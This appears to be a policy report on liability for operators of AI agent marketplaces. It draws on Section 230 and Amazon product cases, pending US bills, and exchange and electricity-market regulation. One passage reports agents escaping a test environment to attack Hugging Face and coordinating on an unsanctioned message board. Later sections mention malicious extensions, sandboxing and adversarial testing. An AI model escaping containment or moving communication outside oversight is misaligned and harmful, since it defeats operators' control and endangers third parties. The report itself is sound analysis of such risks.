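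Courts disagree on claims about a platform's design. In *Daniel v. Armslist* (2019), a man under a court order not to have guns bought one through a website for private sales, then killed his wife and two other people. His wife's daughter argued that the site's design made illegal purchases easy. Wisconsin's highest court held that Section 230 barred the claim.

A federal appeals court ruling from the same year, *HomeAway v. Santa Monica*, is more helpful to the neighbour. The city had banned rental sites from completing bookings for homes not on its register. The court upheld the ban because a site could check each booking without reviewing or removing any listing. A licence check before a gas job works in much the same way. But Santa Monica had passed a specific rule, whereas the neighbour would have to rely on a general duty of care.

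Automatic matching adds another uncertainty. In *Force v. Facebook* (2019), a federal appeals court in New York treated an algorithm that matches people with content as part of publishing. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), another in Philadelphia held that a platform's recommendations can be its own speech, which Section 230 does not protect. The repair marketplace awards the job instead of only recommending a contractor, so the neighbour has a better argument than someone harmed by a recommended video would have, but the outcome could depend on which court hears the case.

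### When Amazon answers for other people's goods

Amazon has faced dozens of lawsuits over dangerous products sold by independent sellers on its site, with mixed results, according to Consumer Reports. These cases are the closest American precedents for holding a marketplace liable for products it neither made nor owned.

In *Oberdorf v. Amazon*, a dog collar broke and the recoiling lead blinded Heather Oberdorf in one eye. Amazon had listed the collar and taken the payment, but the seller had shipped it and could no longer be found. In 2019, a federal appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable as a seller under Pennsylvania law. The court considered whether anyone else was available to compensate the victim, whether liability would encourage safety, whether Amazon was better placed than customers to keep dangerous products off the market, and whether it could spread the cost.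 It also held that Section 230 did not protect Amazon from claims over its role in selling the collar, though it did bar claims that Amazon should have published a warning.

The full appeals court then set that decision aside to rehear the case and asked Pennsylvania's highest court for guidance. The parties settled before the state court answered.

In *Bolger v. Amazon* (2020), a California appeals court held that Amazon could be strictly liable for a replacement laptop battery that exploded and burned a customer. Amazon had stored the battery, charged her for it and sent it in Amazon packaging. The court reasoned that Amazon had placed itself between the seller and the buyer and controlled the terms of the sale. In 2021, another California court extended this reasoning to a hoverboard that the seller, not Amazon, had shipped. But the Texas Supreme Court held that year that Amazon was not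 the seller of a remote control it had stored and shipped, because Amazon had never owned it.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) used regulation instead. In July 2024, it decided unanimously that Amazon was a "distributor" of more than 400,000 products, including carbon monoxide detectors that failed to work. Independent sellers had sold all of them through Amazon's storage and delivery service. The case concerned recalls, not compensation. Arnold & Porter's *Amazon is a CPSA distributor of products* (2024) describes an administrative judge's earlier order, which required Amazon to stop sales, notify customers, confirm that customers had destroyed the products before giving refunds, and report every month.

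The Commission issued its final order in January 2025. Amazon (2025) then sued, complaining that the Commission had targeted one company instead of clarifying the law for all marketplaces. Foley & Lardner's *The CPSC and Amazon* explains that the suit challenges the constitutionality and scope of the Commission's actions. The court does not appear to have ruled.

| Case | Amazon's role | Result for Amazon |
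|---|---|---|
| *Oberdorf* | Listed the product and took payment | Could be liable, but the full court set the ruling aside |
| *Bolger* | Also stored and shipped it | Could be liable |
| Texas remote control case | Also stored and shipped it | Not liable, because it never owned the product |
| CPSC orders | Also stored and shipped the products | Responsible for recalls, which Amazon is challenging |

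None of these rules directly covers a boiler repair, because strict product liability does not normally apply to services. By analogy, *Oberdorf* supports the neighbour's claim most strongly, because the contractor cannot pay and the operator could have kept unlicensed contractors out and spread the cost of accidents. *Bolger* also supports it, because the repair marketplace chose the contractor and so controlled the deal more tightly than Amazon did when it let customers choose a battery.

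A test based on ownership or storage would exempt almost every agent platform, since most handle only messages and payments. That seems a poor way to decide who is responsible for safety. A company whose software picks every winner has at least as good a chance to check a licence as a company with a warehouse has to inspect goods.

### Agents chosen while the work is under way

An orchestrating agent can make the chain of responsibility much longer. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*'s blog as a master's student in law, argues that existing legal doctrines assume one developer, one deployer and one user. In a multi-agent system, company X's agent may pass work to company Y's, which calls on company Z's, in a combination that nobody chose in advance.

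Srinivasan thinks this makes three doctrines harder to apply. The component-parts doctrine assumes that somebody chose fixed parts and assembled them. An orchestrating agent picks its parts during the job, so a court would have to decide whether a developer who never specified the parts counts as the assembler. Vicarious liability requires a person or company that authorised the agent to act, and the chain of authority may break when work passes between companies. Joint liability requires evidence of what each company contributed, which may not exist if nobody recorded the handoffs.

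AB 316 does not solve this. It stops each company from blaming its own AI's autonomy, but each can still blame the other two.

The third point is the most convincing. Courts already divide fault among people who never planned to work together, such as the drivers in a three-car crash, so an unplanned combination of agents doesn't make dividing fault impossible. But a court needs to know what each party did. This is easier to establish on a marketplace than in an open network, because the marketplace operator may have the only complete record.

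#### Presuming that the orchestrating agent's developer is responsible

Srinivasan wants handoffs to be recorded, agents to have verifiable identities, and legislators to set rules for dividing liability. The options for those rules are joint and several liability, liability in proportion to fault, and a rebuttable presumption that the orchestrating agent's developer bears primary responsibility.

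With the presumption, an injured person would know whom to sue without first working out which of several agents failed. It also suits the kitchen renovation, in which a householder's orchestrating agent invented the two-second rule by itself, because the developer could have trained the agent to ask for gas licences.

It works less well when the operator is a different company. Suppose a property company runs a repair system for its buildings and licenses the orchestrating agent from a software firm. The property company sets a rule that gives each job to the first contractor to accept, without a licence check. The orchestrating agent correctly identifies a gas repair and offers it to the available agents. An unlicensed contractor accepts first, and the repair injures a neighbour.

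The software firm would be presumed responsible, although it did not write the rule and perhaps never saw the job. It could rebut the presumption by proving what the rule was, but the property company has the settings and logs. If the firm succeeded, the neighbour would have to bring a new claim against someone else. If it failed, it would pay €40,000 and might then sue the property company for a contribution. The software firm would probably raise its prices for every customer, including those that check licences.

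This pressure has some merit. The firm might refuse to license its agent to anyone who turns off a built-in licence check. But it would then be taking over one of the operator's powers, and smaller customers might have good reasons to want different settings.

The original repair marketplace presents a simpler problem. It has no orchestrating agent, only fixed code, so there is no developer to presume responsible.

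A presumption against whoever set the matching rule and could have changed it would fit both cases better. That party usually has the records needed to show that the rule was sound or that something else caused the accident. However, a court may first have to decide who the operator was, which can take a long time, as it has in blockchain cases. If the orchestrating agent wrote the rule itself and no company could override it, Srinivasan's presumption against the developer is still the better starting point.

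### Lawsuits or new laws

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new safety rules. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that safety is best guaranteed if "the creators are liable for what they build and generate", according to *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026). Bessent has also ruled out using the government to shield AI companies from liability, *If AI is going to destroy humanity* (Pringle, 2026) reports.

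Existing law may leave gaps in liability for AI agents. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) quotes legal experts who note that few precedents settle who pays for damage by a rogue agent or how careful a developer has to be. Stanciuc adds that the main federal hacking law requires proof of intent, which is hard to establish when an agent acts by itself. Gabriel Weil warns that agents could do things that would be crimes if a human did them, and that nobody might be liable. Bessent's "creators" are developers, and Eastland describes a dispute between the companies that design AI and those that deploy it. A company that only runs the market doesn't clearly belong to either group.

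Recent events help explain the focus on developers. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that its agents had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes an investigation by the research group METR, which found that more than 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. OpenAI built the models, ran the agents and was responsible for the test environment, so there was no separate operator to consider.

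Several bills in Congress would change who can sue or whom they can sue:

- Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy's AI Agent Accountability Act concerns hacking. According to 葉 (2026), in *美國參議員推AI Agent責任法案 防範惡意自動化攻擊*, a Taiwanese news report, developers would face criminal and civil liability if they failed to take reasonable precautions and knew, or should have known, that their agents could hack. The bill also covers "operators", but that means people who run agents, not marketplaces.
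- Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, as Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, explains. Stanciuc reports that developers would be liable even if they had taken reasonable care.
- Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act would classify AI systems as products, according to Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*.

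None of these would help the neighbour much against the repair marketplace, because the accident did not involve hacking, the operator did not develop the agents, and its matching rule is probably not AI. Trahan's draft might help against the developer of the contractor's agent if the neighbour could show that the agent caused the injury.

Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July 2026, covers platforms more fully, but partly by limiting their power to exclude agents. FindKnowDo's *Senator Warner Circulates Draft Bill on AI Agents* summarises an earlier draft, under which agents acting for individuals would need specific consent before handing their authority to other agents. A platform could block such an agent only if it was unregistered, repeatedly enabled malicious activity, or no longer had its user's consent. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act Section-by-Section*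 (2026) lists "large online platform" among the draft's defined terms, so a small repair site might not have to comply. It is unclear whether a large site could still turn away an agent whose owner has no gas licence. Rejecting the agent's bid without disconnecting it might comply with the Act, but the final wording should make that clear.

The bills face political obstacles too. Hawley's support for new AI rules puts him at odds with the White House and much of the Republican Party, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). Members of the Congress elected in November 2026 have shown more willingness to regulate. But Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto.

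## What financial exchanges and electricity markets show

The bills before Congress mostly concern companies that build or use AI, but American law already regulates the organisations that write the rules of two older kinds of market. Stock exchanges and electricity market operators need official approval for many of their rules, even though they do not own the shares or the power plants. Firms used automated trading in these markets long before they used language models there, so there are years of experience with rules for how one firm's software deals with another's.

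### Asking permission to change a rule

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises US stock exchanges. Section 19(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires an exchange to file any proposed rule change with the SEC, which publishes it and invites comments. The SEC approves the change if it is consistent with the Act and rejects it if not. Among other things, the Act requires exchanges to design their rules to prevent fraud, protect investors and the public interest, and avoid unfair discrimination between customers. Some changes, including most new fees, take effect as soon as the exchange files them, but the SEC can suspend them.

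Under such a system, the repair marketplace would have had to publish the two-second rule before using it. An association of gas engineers could have pointed out that nobody would be checking licences. But public comment is less useful against dangers that appear only when many traders' programs react to each other.

### The flash crash

At 2:32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, the fund manager Waddell & Reed began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 share index. The order was worth about $4.1 billion, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *'Flash crash' report*. The firm's algorithm aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time, according to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*. If other traders traded 50,000 contracts in one minute, the algorithm would try to sell 4,500 in the next.

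High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and resold them, largely to one another. This raised the trading volume, which made the algorithm sell faster even though few new buyers had arrived. In one 14-second period, these traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fall in prices spread from futures to shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average dropped by nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value.

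FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that about 2 billion shares traded between 2:40 and 3:00 that afternoon, more than 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But some shares and funds had no buyers left, and they then traded for as little as a penny or as much as $100,000. These prices came from "stub quotes", which some firms posted to meet a duty to offer prices at all times and never expected anyone to accept.

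After the close, the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from the last price before 2:40, as the SEC explained soon afterwards. If that last price was $40, they would cancel a sale at $15 but not one at $17. They cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

An official report, which the blog Misunderstood Finance (2010) reprinted in part, concluded that automated selling programs and other trading algorithms can together cause disorderly markets. No single program had to malfunction for this to happen. There was also some deliberate manipulation. In 2015, prosecutors charged Navinder Singh Sarao, a London trader, with offences including "spoofing", or placing large orders that he planned to cancel. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though people still disagree about how much his manipulation contributed to the crash.

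### Circuit breakers and a shared record

A circuit breaker helped end the crash. At 2:45, the futures exchange's software paused E-mini trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover soon after it restarted. The stock exchanges had circuit breakers too, but these would trigger only if the Dow fell 10%, and it had fallen about 9%.

The SEC and the exchanges then introduced pauses for individual shares. Under the current version, called "limit up/limit down", software blocks trades too far from a share's average price over the previous five minutes. For most large companies, the limit is 5% either way, so a share averaging $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, every exchange pauses trading in that share for at least five minutes. The market-wide circuit breakers now halt trading for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% or 13%, and for the rest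 of the day if it falls 20%. They halted trading four times in March 2020.

The pauses for individual shares have not worked as well. On 24 August 2015, exchanges imposed nearly 1,300 of them, mostly on funds that hold baskets of shares. Traders struggled to value funds when some of the shares in them had stopped trading, so some pauses may have prolonged the confusion. Encyclopedia.pub calls the post-2010 rules inadequate to protect investors that day.

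Investigators took almost five months to reconstruct the 2010 crash, partly because each exchange kept its own records. In 2012, the SEC ordered the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database that follows every order from start to finish. The exchanges and brokers have since fought over who should pay for it. In November 2026, the SEC proposed taking direct control of the database, as Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports. The SEC would take over from the 29 exchanges and associations that govern it, with funding from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

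Agent marketplaces could have the same problem. If a chain of agents spans three marketplaces, each operator has only part of the record and a reason to let the others pay for combining the parts.

### Why brokers do some of the checking

Willkie's *SEC Adopts Regulation Systems Compliance and Integrity* (2014) lists another reform that followed the crash, the Market Access Rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The rule applies to brokers, not exchanges. Before an order reaches an exchange, the broker must check that it isn't an obvious mistake and doesn't exceed the customer's credit limit. The broker must control these checks itself, so it can't let customers send unchecked orders through its exchange connection.

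Brokers are chosen because they can see a trading firm's orders across exchanges, while each exchange sees only its own. Suppose a firm has a limit of $10 million, and its faulty program sends orders worth $4 million to each of three exchanges. Each exchange sees a normal amount, but the broker sees the $12 million total and can stop the last order.

Brokers can also cause the problem. In late July 2012, Knight Capital, a large broker, installed new code on seven of its eight servers. On 1 August, the eighth ran an old program, which sent more than 4 million orders to the market while trying to fill 212 customer orders. Knight lost over $460 million in about 45 minutes. In 2013 it paid $12 million in the SEC's first case under the Market Access Rule.

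The European Union gives the market's operator more of this work. Under Article 48 of MiFID II, a directive on financial markets that has applied since 2018, a trading venue must be able to reject orders above set limits on size and price. It must also require its members to test their algorithms, and provide an environment for those tests. Members must mark orders that come from an algorithm and identify the algorithm. Firms that trade with algorithms have similar duties under Article 17, so a bad order should have to get past both the firm and the venue.

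| Precaution | Who takes it in the US | Who takes it in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Block oversized or badly priced orders | Mainly the broker | The trading firm and the venue |
| Test traders' algorithms | Mainly the broker, largely under industry guidance | The trading firm, in an environment the venue provides |
| Test the market's own systems | The exchange | The venue |
| Pause trading in one share | All exchanges together | Each venue, with its own thresholds |

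The European approach to testing would suit agent platforms better, because a rule's effect depends on which models interact under it, and only the operator can provide a realistic copy of its own market to test in. The American approach to pauses would also help, because a common pause keeps agents from avoiding it by switching marketplaces. Without one, if a repair marketplace stops gas jobs after a run of accidents, agents can post them on another marketplace within seconds. However, someone would need the authority to impose a common pause.

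### What Nasdaq did wrong

On 18 May 2012, Facebook's shares began trading on Nasdaq. To find an opening price, Nasdaq's software matched the buy and sell orders that had built up that morning. It then checked whether anyone had cancelled an order during the calculation and, if so, started again. So many people were changing their orders that it couldn't finish.

Nasdaq's managers held an emergency call and had staff remove a few lines of code, without understanding the underlying problem. Trading began at 11:30, but the opening price left out everything that had arrived after 11:11. More than 38,000 orders missed the opening, and 30,000 of them stayed stuck for over two hours, according to the SEC (2013). Nasdaq also ended up with a short position of more than 3 million Facebook shares in an account that its rules did not allow, and made about $10.8 million by closing the position.

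The SEC fined Nasdaq $10 million, then a record for an exchange. It found that Nasdaq had broken several of its own rules, including price/time priority, which requires filling the best-priced orders first and, among orders at the same price, the earliest first. Nasdaq settled without admitting or denying the findings.

The SEC's *Order Granting Approval of a Proposed Rule Change to Amend Rule 4626* (2013) then tested how far rule filing protects a market's users. Nasdaq already had an approved rule that capped its total payments for most system failures at $500,000 a month or its insurance payout, whichever was greater. It proposed a special fund of up to $62 million for the Facebook losses, open only to firms that gave up all their other claims over the opening.

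Fourteen of the 17 letters from the public raised concerns. The bank UBS put its own losses above $350 million and called the fund "woefully inadequate". The SEC approved the fund anyway, eight months after the filing. In this procedure it could only approve or disapprove Nasdaq's proposal, though a separate section of the Act lets it amend an exchange's rules itself. Disapproval would have left the much lower limit in place. Business Insurance (2015) reports that firms that make markets in shares lost an estimated $500 million and that Nasdaq eventually repaid about $41.6 million.

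A public procedure therefore did not stop the operator from writing a rule that limited its own liability. Eight months would also be very slow for a marketplace fixing a dangerous matching rule, although the number of objections caused part of the delay here.

### Testing the software but not the rule

The SEC proposed Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity) in March 2013, partly in response to the Facebook and Knight failures, according to Mondaq. It adopted the regulation in November 2014. eCFR's *Regulation SCI* (2014), from the government's online collection of federal rules, requires an exchange to:

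- test its systems and every change to them before use
- run regular stress tests and keep backups that can restore critical systems within two hours of a wide-scale disruption
- tell the SEC immediately about a significant failure, and send a written report within 24 hours
- estimate in its final report how many parties lost something and how much they lost
- review its compliance every year

It must also warn affected members promptly and report planned changes each quarter. These duties would have helped at Moltbook, where outside researchers found the exposed key rather than the operator.

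Under Regulation SCI, a system has a compliance failure if it breaks the law or the exchange's own rules. Stuck orders count because they broke price/time priority. The two-second rule on the repair marketplace would pass the same test, provided the software chose the first qualifying bid. The SEC examines whether a rule is acceptable when an exchange files it, and Regulation SCI then helps to make the software follow it. If an agent platform had only the duty to make its software follow its rules, it could meet that duty and still consistently produce dangerous matches.

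Regulation SCI also covers alternative trading systems, smaller markets that match orders without being full exchanges, if they handle enough trading. One way to qualify is to handle at least 1% of all US trading in listed shares, by value, in at least four of the past six months. This test is sensible because it measures the activity that could go wrong, whereas the Digital Services Act counts human users. A market has six months to prepare once it passes the threshold.

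### When investors can sue an exchange

US exchanges are also regulators. The SEC delegates to them the power to oversee and discipline their member brokers, and courts give them absolute immunity from private lawsuits over that work. Without immunity, any broker that an exchange suspended might sue.

The Facebook lawsuits tested how far this protection extends. Insurance Journal's *Nasdaq Denied Immunity for Some Investors' Claims Over Facebook IPO* (2013) reports that Judge Robert Sweet let investors pursue negligence claims over the "design, testing and touting" of Nasdaq's software but not over its decision to keep trading open. Sweet thought immunity for systems built to increase trading would leave the profit motive unchecked. The law firm Steptoe interprets the decision as separating what Nasdaq did before the share sale from what it did during and after it. Nasdaq settled with the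 investors for $26.5 million in 2015.

In the Second Circuit's *City of Providence, et al. v. BATS Global Markets, Inc., et al* (2017), the distinction depended on what the exchange was doing rather than when it did it. Pension funds and other investors accused seven exchanges of favouring high-frequency traders by selling them detailed data feeds, space for their computers next to the exchanges' own, and complex order types. An order type is a ready-made instruction for handling a bid. The investors described one that hid an order until the share reached a certain price, then moved it ahead of others in the queue.

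The court rejected the exchanges' claim of immunity. It listed six activities that earlier cases had protected: disciplining members, enforcing rules against them, interpreting securities law, referring members to the authorities, announcing cancelled trades, and amending bylaws closely tied to regulation. When an exchange sells products and runs its market, it acts as a regulated business and can be sued like one. The court ruled before the investors' allegations were tested, so it did not decide whether the exchanges had misled anyone.

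The same court had earlier protected the New York Stock Exchange from claims that it knowingly let member firms trade illegally. If agent marketplaces had similar immunity, the neighbour in the repair case could sue over the two-second rule but not over the operator's failure to suspend a contractor it knew was unlicensed. That would protect some of the worst conduct. Exchanges get this protection because they exercise delegated government power under the SEC's supervision. A private marketplace that writes a code of conduct and bans a few agents has no such power or supervision, so it should not get the immunity.

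SEC approval of a product was not a complete defence either. The exchanges argued that the SEC had approved these services and that investors knew about them. The court answered that investors could still complain that the exchanges had not disclosed the services' full effects. It also noted a 2015 settlement in which the SEC had accused another exchange, EDGA, of offering order types that worked differently from the descriptions it had filed. A regulator that approves written rules therefore also has to check that the code matches them.

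### The rules of electricity markets

In much of the US, a non-profit grid operator runs an auction for electricity. Power plants offer quantities and prices, and the operator's software accepts the cheapest offers until supply meets demand. Each plant with an accepted offer normally gets the price of the most expensive accepted offer, with adjustments for crowded power lines.

The operator files its prices and market rules with the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) in a public document called a tariff. The Federal Power Act requires the terms to be "just and reasonable" and not unduly discriminatory. The operator normally files a change at least 60 days before it takes effect. FERC can reject the change, delay it for up to five months, or later order a different rule if the change turns out badly. Most of Texas has a separate grid, which the state regulates.

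Each market under FERC also has an independent monitor with access to the bids. Under reforms from 2008, the monitor reports suspected manipulation to FERC and recommends changes to badly designed rules. Recommending rule changes is an unusual and valuable task for a monitor, because an operator may not want to admit that its own rule caused a problem.

A case involving JPMorgan shows why both tasks matter. California's grid operator paid power plants extra if their costs exceeded their market earnings, so that they wouldn't lose money by running when needed. From 2010, the bank submitted bids that triggered large extra payments without much benefit to the grid. The operator's monitoring staff noticed and reported the pattern, and the operator changed its rules. In 2013 the bank paid $410 million to settle FERC's allegations about its bidding in California and the Midwest.

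Market monitors can't force anyone to act on their findings. After a winter storm in February 2021, the Texas monitor concluded that the grid operator had kept prices at the emergency maximum for about 32 hours too long, at an estimated cost of $16 billion. The state's utility commission refused to correct the prices. Two years later, the Texas Supreme Court ruled that the grid operator had sovereign immunity from lawsuits, even though it is a private non-profit company.

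### California, 2000–01

California opened its wholesale electricity market in 1998. The state's three large utilities had to sell many of their power plants and buy most of their electricity in short-term auctions. The state also froze the prices that most customers paid, so the utilities could not pass on higher costs. Two new organisations ran the auctions and the grid under rules that FERC had approved.

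In 2000, drought reduced California's supply of hydroelectric power, gas became expensive and demand rose. The average wholesale price of electricity rose from about $30 per megawatt-hour in December 1999 to more than $300 a year later. The state had rolling blackouts in 2001, and the utility Pacific Gas and Electric went bankrupt that April.

| Weakness in the rules | How sellers and traders used it |
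|---|---|
| Utilities had to buy most of their power at the last minute | Power companies could hold back supply or ask for more, because the utilities had little choice |
| The price limit applied in California but not always to imports | In "Ricochet", traders bought power in California, sent it out of the state and sold it back as an import at a higher price |
| The grid operator paid traders to schedule power against the flow on a crowded line, but could not see routes outside its grid | In "Death Star", traders scheduled a circular route, collected the payment and relieved no congestion |

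To illustrate Death Star with invented figures, suppose the grid operator pays $50 per megawatt-hour for power sent opposite to the flow on a crowded line. Enron schedules 100 megawatt-hours in that direction and collects $5,000. It also schedules the same amount back to the starting point on lines outside the operator's grid, for $1,000. Enron makes $4,000, although no electricity has moved and the line is as crowded as before.

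The traders were to blame for such schemes. Enron's lawyers had described Death Star and Ricochet in memos, and three of its traders later pleaded guilty to criminal charges. But the rule-writers had created the opportunities by offering a payment for congestion relief that the operator could not verify, and by setting a price limit that traders could avoid by trading across the state border. FERC's staff concluded in 2003 that a shortage of supply, flawed market design and inconsistent rules had made the manipulation possible.

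Spending on wholesale power rose from $2.04 billion in the summer of 1999 to $8.98 billion in the summer of 2000. The economists Severin Borenstein, James Bushnell and Frank Wolak attributed 59% of the increase, about $4.1 billion, to market power, which is sellers' ability to charge more than they could in a competitive market. A seller that asks for a high price when buyers can't refuse may be breaking no rule, so punishing manipulators would not have removed most of this cost. Long-term contracts could have removed most of it by giving the utilities power at prices agreed in advance.

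The rule-writers faced few consequences. One of the two new organisations closed, and the state replaced the other's board of industry representatives. No court made the legislators, the state's utility commission or FERC compensate customers for the market's design. Federal courts also rejected several lawsuits against power companies because the claims would have required judges to second-guess prices under FERC's authority. Under this principle, the filed-rate doctrine, regulation can weaken liability. A law that requires agent marketplaces to file their rules should therefore specify whether people can still sue over the harm those rules cause.

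In 2005, Congress made it easier to punish traders by banning manipulation of electricity markets and allowing FERC to impose fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation.

### How far the comparison holds

Exchanges and grid operators differ from most agent platforms in four ways.

| Feature | Exchanges and electricity markets | Agent platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Brokers have licences and capital; electricity traders give financial guarantees | Often anyone who can register an agent |
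| Actions | Mostly offers with a price and quantity | Messages, promises and requests for physical work |
| Regulator | Specialised, with years of data | Several, depending on what the agents trade |
| Failure | Often visible in prices or system records within minutes | May take months to appear |

The Market Access Rule works because customers reach the exchange through a broker that has a licence and money to lose. A householder who runs a buying agent has no such intermediary. An operator could require every agent to have an identified sponsor that accepts responsibility for it, perhaps the company that supplies the agent or handles its payments. This would shut out some people who run their own agents, so it makes more sense on a platform for gas repairs than on one for second-hand books.

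Exchanges can use precise automatic limits because their members choose from a narrow set of actions. A program can immediately check whether a share is 5% above its recent average. But it can't determine from the price whether a contractor is competent. For example, a price limit would not catch an unlicensed contractor who bids €400 for a job that normally costs €400. An operator can make part of the deal just as precise by adding fields for the kind of work and the licence number. Magentic Marketplace already had fixed fields for items and prices. The free text that agents exchange would still be hard to check.

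Each of these markets has more than one regulator. The flash crash began in futures, which the CFTC regulates, and spread to shares, which the SEC regulates. In California, FERC supervised wholesale prices while the state controlled what customers paid, and the conflict between the two helped to bankrupt a utility. The problem is harder for an agent platform, because a single boiler repair can involve gas safety, consumer law and payments. A general regulator of agent platforms would not know enough about boilers, but it could require operators to keep records and test their rules, while the gas authority decided who needs a licence.

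Exchanges can also measure their failures quickly and sometimes undo them. Nasdaq could count its stuck orders, and after the flash crash exchanges cancelled thousands of trades by the evening. An operator could count some failures almost as easily, such as one phone promised to two buyers, and might reverse the payments, but it can't undo physical harm such as a gas explosion. A pause that begins after the first accident is much less useful than a check before the job, so admission rules matter more for physical work than for shares.

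These differences weaken the case for copying the detailed rules, but not for copying the basic division of responsibility. Both fields punish traders for their own misconduct and regulate the people who design the market, and California shows why punishing traders alone isn't enough. An independent monitor also seems worth copying for large agent platforms, because it can identify a harmful rule even when every participant has obeyed it, though its cost would be hard to justify for a marketplace with 40 customers. FERC approved California's rules before the crisis, so a regulator's approval should not excuse an operator that later sees its rule hurting people and leaves it in place.

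## What a duty on operators could require

A marketplace operator whose participants are householders and boiler repairers would need different duties from a stock exchange or grid operator. Several recent publications list possible measures, although none is about a marketplace quite like this one.

Reid and colleagues describe controls but don't recommend that governments require any of them. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) do recommend measures, but for a future economy of agents. They think artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, might first emerge from many specialised agents trading with each other. They would keep this trade in a "sandbox" with guarded connections to the outside world, and they acknowledge that many of their measures still need development.

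In *If an Agent Extension Can Act as You, Marketplaces Need Minimum Duties*, Bouzoukas (2026) makes recommendations for existing marketplaces that offer extensions, which are add-ons that let an agent do new things, such as read files or send messages. Bouzoukas was responding to news that the malware-scanning service VirusTotal had detected hundreds of malicious extensions in one marketplace.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, is voluntary guidance mainly for organisations that deploy agents. It recommends limiting the tools and data an agent can access, requiring human approval at important points, and testing agents before and after launch. An operator could use these steps, but would have to adapt them to agents it does not own.

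### A menu of duties

| Duty | Harm it addresses | Main cost | How to check compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and admission checks | Unqualified or banned participants | Honest participants may fail the check | Compare a sample of accounts with public registers |
| Testing rules in simulation | Rules that work badly when agents interact | Building a realistic test market | Rerun the tests with different models |
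| Interaction logs | Accidents that nobody can explain | Loss of privacy and trade secrets | Pick an old deal and ask the operator to reconstruct it |
| Circuit breakers | Failures that spread quickly | Lost trade after false alarms | Trigger one in a drill |
| Incident reports | Repeated accidents with the same cause | Staff time and bad publicity | Compare reports with complaints and insurance claims |
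| Filing of rule changes | Dangerous rules that no outsider has seen | Delay | Compare the filed rule with the running code |
| Insurance or bonds | Victims who get no compensation | Premiums, which may exclude small firms | Ask the insurer to confirm the cover |

Most of these duties need both a contract and software, which Reid and colleagues call the agreement and infrastructure layers. For a licence check, the contract defines gas work and obliges contractors to keep their licence details up to date. The software then rejects any bid for gas work that lacks a valid licence number. The experiments with written bans suggest that the contract alone would achieve little. But only a contract can oblige a contractor to hand over its private logs after an accident or accept an arbitrator's decision.

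### Checks before agents trade

Tomašev and colleagues would admit an agent only after linking its cryptographic identifier to the verified legal identity of its owner. The same would apply to any agent it helps to create. Bouzoukas wants marketplaces to verify who published an extension and to detect later changes, so that nobody can hide its origin by re-uploading it. On the repair marketplace, an equivalent rule would link each bidding agent to the person named on the gas licence.

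A check at admission can go out of date. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical company that authorises its agent to spend up to $20,000 on server hardware, then realises it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The agent checked its authority only once, when negotiations began days earlier, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Similarly, a gas licence can expire between registration and a job. The operator should therefore check the register again just before it awards the work, which takes little effort if software can do it.

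Identity checks needn't reveal everything about a participant. Reid and colleagues mention cryptographic methods that let an agent prove it has enough money without disclosing its balance. A contractor could similarly prove that they have a gas licence without giving their home address to every buyer's agent.

Before launching the two-second rule, the operator could have tested it on simulated contractors. Suppose one in ten had no licence, but they won four in ten jobs because their agents bid faster. The operator would have learned that its rule favours unlicensed contractors before anyone got hurt. It could then have tested a version that holds all bids until a deadline.

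The test should include several models and some attacks. Reid and colleagues explain that testing one agent alone cannot reliably show how a malicious instruction spreads from agent to agent. They describe joint tests in which the contract requires participants to join and the operator provides the environment. Tomašev and colleagues go further, recommending that testers attack the market continuously while it runs and have authority to halt trade if they find something serious.

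Even a good simulation will miss some of the ways real contractors respond to a rule. Singapore's framework recommends introducing agents gradually, and an operator could do the same with its rules. It might try a new matching rule on painting jobs for a month before using it for gas work, because faulty painting is less dangerous than faulty gas work.

### Records, pauses and reports

Bouzoukas argues that an extension marketplace's own records should show what ran, what access it had, what it changed and when it was stopped. In one example, a finance team installs an extension to reconcile invoices. A week later, a supplier calls because a confidential attachment has leaked, and nobody can tell which extension sent it. After a gas explosion, investigators would similarly want to know which bids arrived, which version of the rule chose between them, and what the operator knew about the winner.

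An operator may be tempted to edit an embarrassing record. Tomašev and colleagues recommend a log in which each entry is cryptographically linked to the one before, so that changing an old entry breaks its link to the next. Reid and colleagues describe a version for several organisations, in which each signs the records of its own agents. The signature commits the organisation to its account but does not prove that the account is true.

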